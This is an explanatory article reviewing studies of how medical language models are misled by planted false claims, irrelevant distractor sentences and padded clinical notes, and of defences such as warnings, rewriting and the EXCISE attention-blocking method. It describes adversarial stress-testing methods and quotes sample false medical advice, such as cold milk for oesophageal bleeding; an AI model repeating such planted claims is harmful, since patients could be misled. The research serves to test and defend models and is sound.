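Bad advice about a real disease is often harder to catch than a made-up disease, which a careful reader could look up and find nothing about. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, that used three kinds of material: real discharge summaries with one fabricated recommendation added, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short scenarios written by physicians. In one summary, the fabricated recommendation was that patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms, and several models accepted it.

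Models accepted false claims more often from discharge notes than from social media, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). With neutrally worded prompts, they accepted close to half of the false recommendations in discharge notes and just under a third of the false claims overall. Mount Sinai reports that the study tested nine models with more than a million prompts, while the University of Nebraska Medical Center reports 20 models and 3.4 million prompts.

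The neutral prompts asked the models to identify incorrect or fabricated information, and the models often failed to do so. These figures therefore measure failure to notice a falsehood, unlike the results for made-up tests and diseases, where the model added new falsehoods of its own.

Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, concluded that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The comparison between hospital notes and Reddit posts can't establish that, because the claims themselves were different. Many Reddit myths are well known, and the models' training data probably included text debunking them, whereas physicians invented the discharge advice for the study. A discharge note is also usually longer than a post, which makes a single false sentence harder to spot. A fair test of style would put the same claim into both kinds of text.

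The study did vary the framing of each claim, and the results only partly support Klang. An appeal to authority made models somewhat more likely to accept a claim. But most of the other persuasive framings lowered acceptance or made little difference, and an appeal to popularity lowered it to about one in eight. Models may have learned to associate arguments like "everyone knows this works" with misinformation.

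### False rules in exam questions

In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of misleading statement on one benchmark. They took 10,932 questions from five sets, including MedQA, and had a model write a misleading sentence in support of each wrong option. In the main test, they added one of these sentences to the question given to the model under study. For example, a false threshold attributed to an authority led a model to switch from the correct management of a melanoma to a wrong one.

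Across 11 model configurations, mean accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. Of the initially correct answers, 51.5% became wrong, and most of these switched to the option the false sentence supported. These drops are much larger than those on MedDistractQA, even though the models were newer and included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The researchers classified each sentence by its apparent source and also by its content:

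| Kind of misleading sentence | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| **By source** | |
| Guideline, discharge note or protocol | 69.5% |
| No source given | 65.2% |
| Patient's own belief or claim | 18.5% |
| **By content** | |
| Made-up exception, such as a reason not to give a drug | 64.1% |
| False threshold or reference value | 60.9% |
| Irrelevant clinical detail | 20.9% |

A claim with no source misled models nearly as much as one attributed to an official source. Models were much more sceptical of claims from patients. This is partly sensible, since a published guideline deserves more trust than a patient's theory from the internet, but a model working only from the prompt can't check whether the guideline exists.

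False rules did about three times as much damage as irrelevant details. Some of that gap may come from differences between the questions, because the researchers matched the type of content to each question. For instance, they added made-up exceptions only to questions about treatment. Still, a false rule bears directly on the answer, whereas an irrelevant detail matters only if the model treats it as evidence.

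When the prompt contained a misleading sentence for every wrong option and a truthful one for the right option, mean accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as without these sentences. However, 18.7% of the originally correct answers became wrong. Other answers went from wrong to right, presumably because the truthful sentence helped.

More reasoning made GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly more resistant to a single false sentence, but it made the Gemini models less resistant. With more reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered more of the original questions correctly, but the false sentence overturned 54.0% of its correct answers, up from 37.5%.

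These scores come from multiple-choice answers, so they measure lost accuracy, not hallucination. A panel of 14 clinicians, clinical students and researchers read the full responses to 89 of the questions. In 34 cases (38.2%), the answer was wrong, the model had relied materially on the false claim, and the potential harm was serious. The model answered correctly and rejected the claim in only five.

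The 38.2% is not a reliable estimate of the general rate of dangerous responses, because the sample seems to have contained an unusually high share of failures. At least 75 of the 89 responses (84%) were wrong, whereas the three configurations that produced them lost between 36.1% and 65.0% of their correct answers in the full test.

The panel also judged that the original answer clearly remained correct in 84.3% of the questions, and that the added sentence was clearly false or irrelevant in 73.0%. Some of the models' "errors" may have been reasonable responses to a plausible claim. However, when Zhou and colleagues counted only the clear falsehoods, the share of responses in the worst category rose to 44.6%, so the ambiguous sentences had not inflated it.

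### Do warnings help?

The one-line warning in the first made-up-detail study reminded the model that the information provided might be inaccurate, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. Klang said in that article that the warning cut errors nearly in half, but the average error rate fell by only a third, though GPT-4o's fell by more than half.

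A later study led by Mount Sinai tested brief safety reminders on 20 models. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* that 19 of the models made fewer potentially harmful choices with the reminders. The study measured choices rather than invented content, so its rates can't be compared with the others in the table.

| Test | What counted as a failure | No warning | Warning |
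|---|---|---|---|
| Omar and colleagues, mean of six models | Elaborating on a made-up detail | 66% | 44% |
| Omar and colleagues, GPT-4o | Elaborating on a made-up detail | 53% | 23% |
| Omar and colleagues, GPT-5 | Adopting or elaborating on a made-up detail | 65% | 7.67% |
| Nordqvist, 20 models | Making a potentially harmful choice | 16.6% | 10.1% |

Zhou and colleagues gave three models a sample of 600 MedMisBench questions and warned them that the added medical context might be false, outdated, irrelevant or misleading. With the warning, the share of correct answers that became wrong fell by 10.1 to 14.0 percentage points, but many failures remained. A warning may work better against a made-up disease than against a false rule because the model has never encountered the disease, while a false rule, such as a wrong threshold, can look much like a real one.

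Warnings could also do harm, and these results don't show how much. In the main MedMisBench test, the added sentence was always misleading, so ignoring it was always right. Most of what a real clinical note contains is true, and a model that has been warned might dismiss a rare but real test result. In a study that plants only false details, rejecting every unfamiliar detail would count as a success. To find out whether a warning helps a model tell true details from false ones or just makes it reject more of both, researchers would need to include real but unfamiliar details too.

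A model can also look things up instead of relying on its own judgement. Zhou and colleagues gave two models a search tool on the benchmark's hardest set, which had only 93 questions. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of correct answers that a false sentence overturned fell from 81.5% to 16.1%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still lost 40.7% of its correct answers with search, so the benefit seems to depend on whether the model can weigh the results against the false claim.

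Earlier tests on irrelevant details were less encouraging, since telling models to ignore such details had no significant effect on their MedDistractQA performance. Because the models and tasks were different, the contrast is only weak evidence that accepting a false detail and being distracted by a true one are separate faults that need separate remedies.

### Hallucinations without a planted falsehood

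In *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions*, Ni, Qadir and colleagues (2026) studied errors in a model's replies to ordinary messages about mental health, rather than messages meant to trick it. They built 2,075 inquiries from four elements: the user's background, the topic, the context (the situation behind the question) and the emotional tone. GPT-4o turned each combination into a message, and Llama 3.3 replied.

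Three annotators checked every reply, counting incorrect clinical statements and made-up resources as hallucinations. They found hallucinations in 6.5% of replies and omissions in 13.2%. An omission meant missing advice that the person could reasonably expect, such as a crisis line in a reply to somebody considering self-harm. This is a broader meaning than in summarisation, where the missing content must have been in the source.

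The two faults were common in different places:

| Topic | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Specific medications | 10.9% | 13.2% |
| Finding professional care | 9.7% | 10.3% |
| Depression | 7.5% | 18.7% |
| Crisis and suicidality | 4.3% | 36.2% |
| Administrative and legal concerns | 0.0% | 6.1% |

Messages about a crisis produced fewer hallucinations than average but by far the most omissions. A hospital that tracked only hallucinations would conclude that the model handled these messages relatively well.

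To find out which elements mattered, the researchers first trained a separate model to predict hallucinations and omissions. The strongest predictors of both were the length of the message and whether its context came from a real online forum. A confused tone also raised the predicted risk of both, and hopeless and anxious tones raised the predicted risk of omission.

The researchers then matched failures with successful replies to messages that were similar in three of the elements, and compared the fourth. Context differed significantly, while user background, topic and tone did not. Messages that led to hallucinations were harder to read than their matches (school grade level 12.7 against 10.1) and longer (21.9 words against 17.1). Messages that led to omissions were also harder to read (12.4 against 9.7) and longer (21.6 words against 12.9), and they had more ambiguous pronouns, subordinate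 clauses and medical terms.

Ni and colleagues conclude that context and tone were most consistently associated with failure. The evidence for context is stronger, since tone mattered only in the predictive model. But the matching may have missed real effects. It showed no effect of topic on omissions, which is hard to believe when the omission rate was 36.2% for crisis messages and 13.2% overall. One possible reason is that only 135 of the 273 omissions had suitable matches, and the unmatched ones may have included many crisis messages.

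In a final comparison, GPT-4o rated six features that might explain why some messages caused failures and very similar ones did not. Ambiguity scored highest for both hallucinations and omissions, followed by missing clinical details for hallucinations and emotional distress for omissions. Some failures came from questions as short as "How long does depression last?", and the suggested fix was to add information, such as which patients the question was about. A longer prompt can therefore help when the extra words make the question more specific.

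The study can't show that irrelevant content causes hallucinations. A person's situation is usually relevant to a question about mental health, and a longer description may also involve a harder problem. The differences in length were also only five to nine words, far less than the amount of unnecessary text in a hospital record. The results better fit the idea that models fail more often when a message is complicated or unclear.

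### Changing the instructions

Instructions are part of the prompt too, and they can change how much a model invents even when the patient's words stay the same. Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 write notes from the same 25 consultations with a series of different prompts and procedures. Three of these experiments gave very different results:

| Errors in 25 notes | First structured prompt | Revised prompt | Facts extracted first |
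|---|---|---|---|
| Major hallucinations | 4 | 1 | 25 |
| Major omissions | 24 | 10 | 47 |
| Minor omissions | 114 | 74 | 188 |

The revised prompt had a more detailed template and style rules. It told the model to include all important negative findings, such as the absence of fever, and to mark the status of a problem as unknown if nobody had mentioned it. It also dropped a line telling the model that every decision was a matter of life and death. The researchers made all these changes at once, so they can't tell which one helped.

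The fall from four major hallucinations to one is weak evidence of an improvement. If both prompts were equally good, five errors would split four to one or five to none more than a third of the time. The fall in omissions is more convincing because the numbers are larger.

In the third experiment, GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. Minor hallucinations rose from 5 to 29. This experiment, one of 18 in the study, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. A mistake in the list can carry over into the note, and the list may lack the context that shows how the facts fit together. Rewriting a note before using it can likewise add invented details.

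Another series of experiments required the model to fill in fixed fields. Improving the instructions reduced major omissions from 61 to none and minor omissions from 130 to 54, but hallucinations fell only from four to three. Apart from the extraction step, changes to the instructions mostly affected omissions. There were so few hallucinations at the start that any improvement was hard to detect.

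Asgari and colleagues write that their best prompts produced fewer errors per note than doctors do, citing earlier work that found about one error and four omissions per human-written note. Their headline figures count only major errors, which makes the advantage look larger than it is. When minor omissions are included, the revised prompt left out about 3.4 items per note, not far below the four in human-written notes.

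### Irrelevant details on their own

To show that irrelevant detail causes hallucination, researchers would have to change only the irrelevant detail and then count invented content. Most of the experiments do only one of these.

Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, describes a test of 12 models on 33 cases written by physicians. Adding a clearly labelled drug advertisement raised the share of responses that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. Irrelevant content can therefore change a treatment choice, but the change doesn't have to involve hallucination. An advertisement for a real drug can be accurate and still be a poor reason to prescribe it, so a model can choose the drug without making anything up.

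In a similar experiment in the GPT-5 retest, Omar and colleagues ran 500 emergency cases with each of 32 social and demographic labels and once without a label, asking the same four questions about care each time. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 flagged the patient for mental health screening in every case. The clinical facts were identical, so the labels changed the recommendations. Again, the researchers counted decisions rather than invented facts.

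Two experiments come closer to meeting both conditions. In the study of made-up details, the long cases had more words but the same medical content, and they led to slightly fewer hallucinations, but this result covers only hallucinations about the planted detail. In the padding experiment on hospital records, template text had little effect on the quality of summaries, but the judge rated overall accuracy, so a small rise in invented content could have gone unnoticed.

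Neither result supports the idea that irrelevant text makes models hallucinate much more, though both are too indirect to rule it out. In the same padding study, diagnostic overcalls (unsupported diagnoses that the researchers had put into the record) did spread into summaries, but that finding belongs with the evidence on false details.

Irrelevant detail could still cause some hallucinations by leading a model to attribute a fact to the wrong person. In the MedDistractQA case of the drowsy man, the candy belonged to a friend of his aunt. If a model wrote "the patient carries candy for low blood sugar" and reached the wrong diagnosis as a result, the benchmark would record only the wrong answer letter, not the false medical history that led to it.

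## Why do models follow details they can recognise as irrelevant?

A model can label a remark irrelevant and still base its answer on it. In one example, Hong and colleagues took an exam question whose correct answer is smudge cells (damaged white blood cells) and added that the patient's aunt has a parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, called the parrot a red herring in its written reasoning, but then used it as a clue and chose teardrop cells, which are misshapen red blood cells.

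This error probably comes partly from how language models combine the words of a prompt. A failure to notice that the remark was irrelevant can't fully explain it.

### How a remark reaches the answer

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, and updates that list in a series of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads add information from earlier tokens to a token's hidden state. Each head gives the earlier tokens weights that add up to one, then combines their information in proportion to those weights. After the last layer, the model uses the hidden state of the prompt's last token to give every possible next token a score, called a logit. In a multiple-choice test, the model's answer is the option letter with the highest logit.

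The weight on an irrelevant word can be small but is not normally zero. Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023) argue in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* that this is a basic weakness of the design, because attention tends to spread over much of the prompt, including irrelevant parts. The word "teardrop" in a remark about a parrot can therefore raise the score of the option "teardrop cells", even though nothing about the patient supports it.

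Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that any word in the prompt becomes more likely to appear in the output, even one chosen at random. Its probability usually started between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, and could rise by a factor of 10 to 100. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found the same effect for whole sentences. In larger models, the repeated sentence gained less probability but other sentences on similar topics gained more, so a larger model may copy less and still be influenced by the prompt.

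Repetition alone can't explain the parrot example, because the scored answer is a letter and the remark doesn't contain it. The word in the remark must make the matching option seem more plausible before the model chooses that option's letter.

An irrelevant sentence can also weaken support for the right answer without suggesting a wrong one. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, put "Computers are useful" in front of "The capital of Germany is". The logit for "Berlin" fell by 1.1, although the added sentence names no other city. The researchers traced part of this kind of drop to a small set of heads that shifted some of their attention from the question to the added text. Those heads mostly contributed less of the information from the question that supported the right answer, rather than pushing directly against it.

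This work used small open models and simple facts, so it may not explain every error on a medical case. But it suggests that a distractor sentence can cause errors both by adding support for a wrong option and by drawing attention away from the evidence for the right one.

### Sentences aimed at one wrong answer

To study the problem in medicine, Hong and colleagues built MedQA-TD, a version of MedQA in which each distractor sentence targets a chosen wrong option. They used bystander and nonliteral sentences, as in MedDistractQA.

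GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote eight candidate sentences for each wrong option in every question. It rejected any that also suggested the correct option, then answered the question with each remaining sentence added. The researchers kept the sentence that gave a wrong option the largest lead over the right one. Two PhD students in geriatric epidemiology reviewed 100 of the finished questions, and neither thought any of the sentences changed the correct answer.

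The nine open models lost 19 to 32 points of accuracy, which was 9 to 20 points more than they lost on MedDistractQA. The nonliteral sentences also steered the models towards particular answers. With these sentences, the share of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that matched the targeted option rose from 17.4% to 45.8%.

The sentence changed answers most often when the right option had only a small lead. Hong and colleagues took the questions that two of the models had answered correctly and sorted them by how far the right option led the wrong option that the sentence targeted. The sentence switched 57% to 78% of answers to the target in the quarter with the smallest lead, compared with 10% to 25% in the quarter with the largest. This supports the idea that stronger models lose less accuracy because they favour the right answer by a wider margin.

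MedQA-TD is a deliberately hard test. It uses the most misleading candidate sentences and puts each one at the end of the case, just before the question. All nine models scored 4.1 to 10.5 points higher when the same sentence came at the start or in the middle.

### Blocking the sentence or switching off heads

If we know which option each added sentence favours, we can check whether a repair removes that sentence's influence. Hong and colleagues compared two repairs on four models. The first left the added sentence in the prompt but blocked all attention to it, so no later word could draw on it. The second switched off a fixed set of attention heads, as Niu and colleagues and Liu and Chu had done. Hong and colleagues chose these heads, 83 to 250 per model, through a search on practice questions.

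They then repeated the test with sentences that hinted at the correct option. These were just as irrelevant, so a model that ignored them should score about the same as it does without them. The table gives mean accuracy over the four models.

| | No added sentence | Hint at a wrong option | Hint at the correct option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 64.9% | 40.8% | 78.5% |
| Selected heads switched off | 57.7% | 58.8% | 32.9% |
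| Attention to the sentence blocked | – | 64.4% | 65.0% |

Blocking attention to the hint almost completely removed its effect. Switching off attention heads seemed to work partly when the hint was wrong, but accuracy collapsed when the hint was right, because the altered models were avoiding whatever option it suggested rather than ignoring the hint.

The likely cause is that the search chose heads using only sentences that pointed to wrong answers, so avoiding the hinted answer always improved the score. Liu and Chu's earlier tests could not have revealed this problem, because the added sentence never gave the right answer. Switching off 2% to 4% of heads raised their models' average accuracy with a distracting sentence from 60.7% to 64.5%, and some of that gain may also have come from avoiding the hinted answer.

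Kukreja and colleagues had more success by leaving the heads on and stopping about ten per model from reading the added context when producing the answer. This recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy across four tasks. The figure was 63% on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions to which they had added irrelevant abstracts. On questions about simple facts, the models could still use a sentence that stated the answer.

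These results don't contradict those of Hong and colleagues, because restricting what a head attends to is closer to blocking a sentence than to removing the head. Kukreja and colleagues also tested whether models could still use real evidence, not whether they overreacted to an irrelevant hint that happened to be right. Their method requires someone to specify which part of the prompt is context, and it doesn't identify which sentences are irrelevant.

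### What the hidden states contain

Blocking attention to a distractor is useful in practice only if software can find the distractor. Treating the most influential sentence as the distractor would often be a mistake, because in an ordinary case that sentence may be the key clinical finding.

Hong and colleagues therefore looked in the model's hidden states for signs that a sentence did not belong in the case. They ran each sentence and the rest of the case through the model separately, then measured how similar the two sets of hidden states were. They called a sentence discordant if its similarity was low compared with that of the other sentences in the case.

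When a distractor changed a right answer to a wrong one, it was the most discordant sentence in 78% to 93% of cases. In questions without a distractor, the most influential sentence was the most discordant in only 12% to 13% of cases, slightly less than the 15% expected by chance. The distractor therefore tended to stand out from the rest of the case, unlike real evidence, even when the model followed it.

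But the researchers calculated the mismatch from separate runs, in which the model had not seen the question. Although the information needed to spot the remark is available, the model may not make that comparison when it answers, so the mismatch doesn't show that the model judges the remark irrelevant and then follows it anyway.

The signal is also hard to find in some models. Nearly all sentences shared a pattern that hid the differences between them. Removing this pattern made the distractor rank first far more often in eight of eleven open models. In MedGemma-27B, the distractor ranked first in only 2% to 17% of cases, whether or not the pattern was removed.

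A similar gap between hidden states and answers appears outside medicine. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) tested whether models could tell true matches from lures in a memory task. A simple classifier using the models' hidden states separated the two far better than the models' own answers did. Removing interference helped more than sharpening the models' attention, which barely helped.

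### How EXCISE finds the sentence

EXCISE, the method that Hong and colleagues propose, blocks a sentence only if it is both influential and discordant. It starts with the model's ordinary answer and calculates the decision margin, the gap between the logits of its two leading options:

margin = logit of the first choice − logit of the second choice

It then blocks attention to each sentence in turn and recalculates the gap between the same two options:

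influence of a sentence = original margin − margin with that sentence blocked

The sentence with the largest influence becomes the candidate. EXCISE next checks how well the candidate fits the case:

discordance = (mean similarity of the other sentences − similarity of the candidate) / standard deviation of the others' similarities

If the discordance exceeds a threshold, EXCISE uses the answer the model gave with the candidate blocked. Otherwise, it keeps the original answer. The threshold was 1 for two of the three main models and 0.5 for the third.

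To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose "teardrop cells" leads "smudge cells" by 1.5 in the parrot case. Blocking a sentence about the patient's blood count reduces the lead to 1.3, so that sentence has an influence of 0.2. Blocking the sentence about the parrot puts "teardrop cells" 1.0 behind, so that sentence has an influence of 2.5 and becomes the candidate. If its similarity to the rest of the case is 0.1, and the other sentences average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, its discordance is (0.5 − 0.1) / 0.2 = 2. This is above the threshold, so EXCISE blocks the sentence.

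In the real example, the sentence about the parrot also had the largest influence and passed the threshold. When that sentence was blocked, Llama-3.1-8B's reasoning led to smudge cells.

This helps explain why the model could call the parrot a red herring and still be misled by it. The details about the parrot stayed in the text, so they could still influence every word the model wrote afterwards. Mentioning the parrot again may even have made things worse. Another possibility is that the written reasoning did not reflect what decided the answer. A single example can't settle this, but written reasoning generally gave little protection against distractors. When Llama-3.1-8B reasoned step by step, its score fell from 67.7% on the original questions to 47.7% with distractors added.

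### Gains and costs

In the three main models, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Meerkat-8B, EXCISE raised accuracy by 16.7 to 22.8 points on MedQA-TD and by 5.0 to 10.7 points on MedDistractQA. On MedQA questions with no distractor, it lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 2.1 points, because it sometimes blocked real evidence. Without the discordance check, blocking the most influential sentence every time lowered accuracy on these questions by 7.9 to 10.2 points.

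Accuracy fell more for some models on the professional medicine questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. Llama's accuracy fell by 4.0 percentage points and Meerkat's by 2.6, while Qwen's rose by 0.4. The set has only 272 questions, so Llama's drop amounts to about 11 questions.

Hong and colleagues explain that a model with more right answers has more of them to lose. On MedQA, EXCISE made 6.4% of Llama's right answers wrong and 4.7% of its wrong answers right. If those rates applied to a model that scored 95%, its score would fall by almost six points. A stronger model's answers may be harder to change, so the actual loss could be smaller, but a small loss on a weak model is little evidence that the loss on a strong model would also be small.

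EXCISE helps overall only if misleading sentences occur often enough. For Llama, more than about 11% of cases would need to contain a sentence as harmful as those in MedQA-TD for the gains to outweigh the losses on ordinary questions. With the milder sentences in MedDistractQA, the threshold would be about 30%.

The method is also slower than answering directly. A case with eight sentences takes 25 passes through the model, and the time per question rose from about 0.04 seconds to between 0.7 and 0.8 seconds. The delay would hardly matter for one patient's question, but it could for a large batch of records.

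EXCISE also missed some distractors. In Llama and Qwen, it recovered 71% to 81% of the answers that MedQA-TD sentences had made wrong, compared with 90% to 94% when the researchers specified which sentence to block. The discordance check failed most often on bystander sentences, possibly because a relative's illness resembles the patient's own history more than a joke does. Remarks about relatives are also more realistic than jokes.

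### Rewriting, identifying and steering

The researchers compared EXCISE with four other defences. The simplest, which Shi and colleagues had introduced for mathematics problems, was an instruction to feel free to ignore irrelevant conditions. Steering adds a fixed adjustment to the model's hidden states, based on their average difference between prompts with and without distractors. In System 2 Attention, the model rewrites the prompt to keep only the relevant text, then answers from the rewrite.

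The fourth defence comes from *Instructing Large Language Models to Identify and Ignore Irrelevant Conditions* (Wu, Shen and Jiang, 2024). The model first judges whether particular details are relevant, and its judgements are then added to the prompt. The table shows accuracy on MedQA-TD. The last three rows include written reasoning, so their natural baseline is the row for reasoning alone.

| Defence | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Meerkat-8B | Seconds per question |
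|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7% | 40.7% | 37.7% | 0.04 |
| Instruction to ignore | 33.2% | 40.5% | 37.6% | 0.04 |
| Steering | 38.3% | 41.8% | 39.7% | 0.04 |
| Rewriting | 36.5% | 55.7% | 45.8% | 3.2–4.2 |
| EXCISE | 56.4% | 57.4% | 59.2% | 0.7–0.8 |
| Reasoning alone | 44.2% | 47.7% | 48.5% | 2.0–6.1 |
| Reasoning, irrelevant details identified first | 39.5% | 47.0% | 43.0% | 10.1–20.3 |
| Reasoning with EXCISE | 61.5% | 61.2% | 64.4% | 2.9–7.3 |

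Rewriting worked when it removed the distractor. Qwen gained little because its rewrites kept the distractor in 86% of the nonliteral cases and 91% of the bystander cases. Llama's rewrites kept it in only 16% and 37% of those cases, respectively. When a rewrite kept the distractor, the average gain was at most 0.9 points.

Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model left out of the main comparison, did even better. Its rewrites kept about one distractor in ten, and rewriting raised its accuracy to 66.8%, slightly above the 66.0% it reached with EXCISE. EXCISE also lowered its score on the original questions by almost two points, while rewriting did not lower it. The advantage of EXCISE may therefore be largest for models that are bad at rewriting. However, rewriting a patient's account can lose or invent details, and a multiple-choice score won't show those errors.

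Weston and Sukhbaatar found that rewriting a prompt to leave out unwanted text helped more when the original prompt was removed. They gave Llama-2-70B-chat trivia questions in which the user also suggested or rejected an answer. Rewriting the prompt without the user's opinion raised accuracy from 62.8% to 80.3%, but keeping the original beside the rewrite reduced this to 74.5%. The opinion could still affect the answer as long as the model could attend to it.

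All three models did worse when they identified irrelevant details first than when they only reasoned, although the method had improved results on mathematics problems. This may be partly because Hong and colleagues had the model judge every sentence, which adds a lot of text, whereas the original method checks only details that seem unrelated to the problem. Meerkat also gave its verdicts in the requested format only 37% of the time, but Llama did so 99% of the time and still didn't improve.

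### Why warnings work better against false details

Warning prompts reduced the errors caused by planted false details, but an instruction to ignore irrelevant information did almost nothing here. The most likely explanation is that the two prompts address different problems. A warning gives the model a claim to check, such as whether a Dellacourt test exists, and the model can respond that it doesn't recognise the test. The remark about the aunt's parrot having teardrop-shaped feathers may be true, so checking it gives the model no reason to reject it, and it can still influence the answer.

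Weston and Sukhbaatar came closest to a direct comparison by trying both kinds of instruction on the same model. Telling it to answer in an unbiased way raised accuracy on the trivia questions with user opinions from 62.8% to 71.7%, but telling it to ignore irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems brought no consistent improvement.

Another reason, according to Wu, Shen and Jiang, is that a general instruction doesn't specify what to ignore. This probably explains part of the problem, but it can't explain all of it, since Llama did no better on MedQA-TD after judging each sentence individually.

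The test format may also matter. When Hong and colleagues tested the instruction, they left the space for reasoning blank and read the answer letter immediately, so the models had no chance to work out which details to set aside. The models warned about made-up tests and diseases could write a full response, and several were much larger. None of these studies gave the same model both kinds of prompt on the same clinical cases, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

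### Cases with several stray remarks

MedQA-TD adds one sentence to an exam case, but a real conversation may contain many irrelevant remarks. To test the effect of more remarks, Hong and colleagues added up to three from other questions. Among the cases the model had got wrong, EXCISE blocked the original distractor in 54% to 80% with one extra remark and in 35% to 64% with three. EXCISE still improved accuracy, but it blocks only one sentence per case and none of the extra remarks targeted a wrong option, so a note with two misleading remarks could be harder.

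The method requires access to a model's attention and hidden states, so a clinic that uses a commercial model over the internet could not apply it. It also requires a fixed list of options, because it calculates the margin between the two leading ones. It therefore cannot be used for summaries or free-text advice, where hallucinations and omissions matter most. The results for EXCISE cover only accuracy, and only in models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the leading systems of late 2026.

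EXCISE is not designed for false medical claims either. A made-up reason to avoid a drug could fit the rest of the case, so the discordance check would probably miss it.

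## Does cutting a note to its key terms reduce errors?

Irrelevant text can lower a model's accuracy, so removing it from the note first might restore some of the lost accuracy. This can work only if the trimming removes the text that causes errors and keeps the text needed for the task. The usual methods range from deleting nothing to deleting every full sentence.

### Five treatments of one note

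Suppose the clinic's record for the woman with the swollen calf contains this note:

> History: Left calf painful and swollen for two days after a long flight. No chest pain or breathlessness.
> Past history: Bleeding stomach ulcer in March, treated in hospital for three days.
> Advice: Call an ambulance if you develop chest pain or have trouble breathing.

The nurse typed the first line today and copied the second from a note written in April. The clinic's software inserted the third, which appears in every caller's note. The table shows what a model would read after each treatment of the note, ordered roughly by how much context the treatment removes.

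| Treatment | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Highlighting | All three lines, with medical terms such as "bleeding stomach ulcer" marked |
| Removing duplicated text | The first line, plus the ulcer in April's note |
| Choosing sections (history only) | The first line |
| Retrieving passages about past bleeding | "Bleeding stomach ulcer in March, treated in hospital" |
| Keeping keywords alone | calf, swollen, flight, chest pain, breathlessness, bleeding stomach ulcer, March, hospital, ambulance |

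Removing duplicates and choosing the history section both leave the same line of today's note, but with only the duplicates removed, a model that has the whole record can still find the ulcer in April's note. The keyword list also keeps the ulcer, but it makes "chest pain" look like a symptom the woman has.

### Highlighting keeps everything

In *Improving Large Language Models’ Summarization Accuracy by Adding Highlights to Discharge Notes* (Koohi Habibi Dehkordi, 2025), GPT-4o summarised 15 discharge notes from heart patients in intensive care. It summarised each note twice, once as plain text and once after software had highlighted terms from a cardiology vocabulary.

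| | Plain note | Highlighted note |
|---|---|---|
| Important items included (completeness) | 88% | 96% |
| False items | 3 of 795 | 2 of 870 |
| True items under the wrong heading | 8 | 2 |
| Redundant or misleading headings | 30 | 4 |

Completeness was higher with highlighting for 13 notes and equal for the other two. If highlighting made no difference, all 13 differences would go in the same direction only about one time in 4,000, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Bias is more plausible, because a researcher who had helped to develop the highlighting software scored all the summaries, and the article does not mention blinding. The prompt wording may also have produced some of the gain, because only the prompt for the highlighted notes told GPT-4o to focus on the highlighted information.

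The difference in false items is too small to support a conclusion. The study's calculation suggests that a reliable test of such a small difference would need about 78,000 items. In one of the errors, GPT-4o changed "or" to "and" between two possible explanations of a finding, which made both sound true. In another, it wrongly called the protein troponin T an enzyme.

A follow-up study, *Fine-Tuning LLaMA2 for Summarizing Discharge Notes* (2025), describes this result as a reduction in hallucinations, but the difference between three errors and two is too small to support that claim. The study's own evidence is somewhat stronger. The researchers trained one copy of a small Llama model on 1,000 highlighted notes and another on the same notes without highlights, then compared them on 100 new notes. In a manual review of 40 notes, completeness was 54.8% with highlights and 47.6% without. An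 automatic score for factual consistency was 67.7 with highlights and 40.2 without.

That rise is the best hint that highlighting reduces unsupported content, but a program produced the score, and the other automatic measures of text quality rose by only two to four points. Clinicians would need to check the summaries to establish whether the 67.7 reflects a fall in hallucinations.

In an earlier test, the software highlighted about 74% of the words in the notes, so the highlights can't have pointed the model to a handful of key facts. They may have worked more like a general request to include the details.

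Neither study tests whether deleting text helps, because the model still received the full note. A misleading remark in the note could therefore still influence the answer, unlike a sentence that EXCISE blocked.

### What F1 measures, and what it can hide

Studies that do delete text mostly report F1, a single score that combines two measures. Precision is the share of the model's reported findings that are correct. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of the true findings that the model reported. F1 is high only if both are high:

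F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 20 patients have diabetes. One model labels 25 patients as diabetic, 15 of them correctly, so its precision is 0.60 and its recall is 0.75. Another model labels only 10 patients as diabetic, all of them correctly, so its precision is 1.00 and its recall is 0.50. Both models have an F1 of 0.67.

The two models have equal F1 scores, although one diagnosed ten patients with a disease they don't have and the other made no false diagnoses. F1 can therefore stay the same after a note is trimmed even if the model invents more findings, because it may also miss fewer.

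### How TRACE removes duplicated text

The largest test of deleting text from notes comes from Stanford. In *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use*, Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) describe TRACE (Template Reuse And Copied Elements), a program they built to remove templated and copied text from patients' records.

TRACE starts with logs from Epic, whose record system serves hospitals with more than half of American acute-care beds. The logs show which templates and earlier notes supplied text for each new note, but not which words came from them. To find those words, TRACE compares the note with each source and finds the longest run of characters they share. It then repeats the search in the text on either side of that run, ignoring any match shorter than 50 characters.

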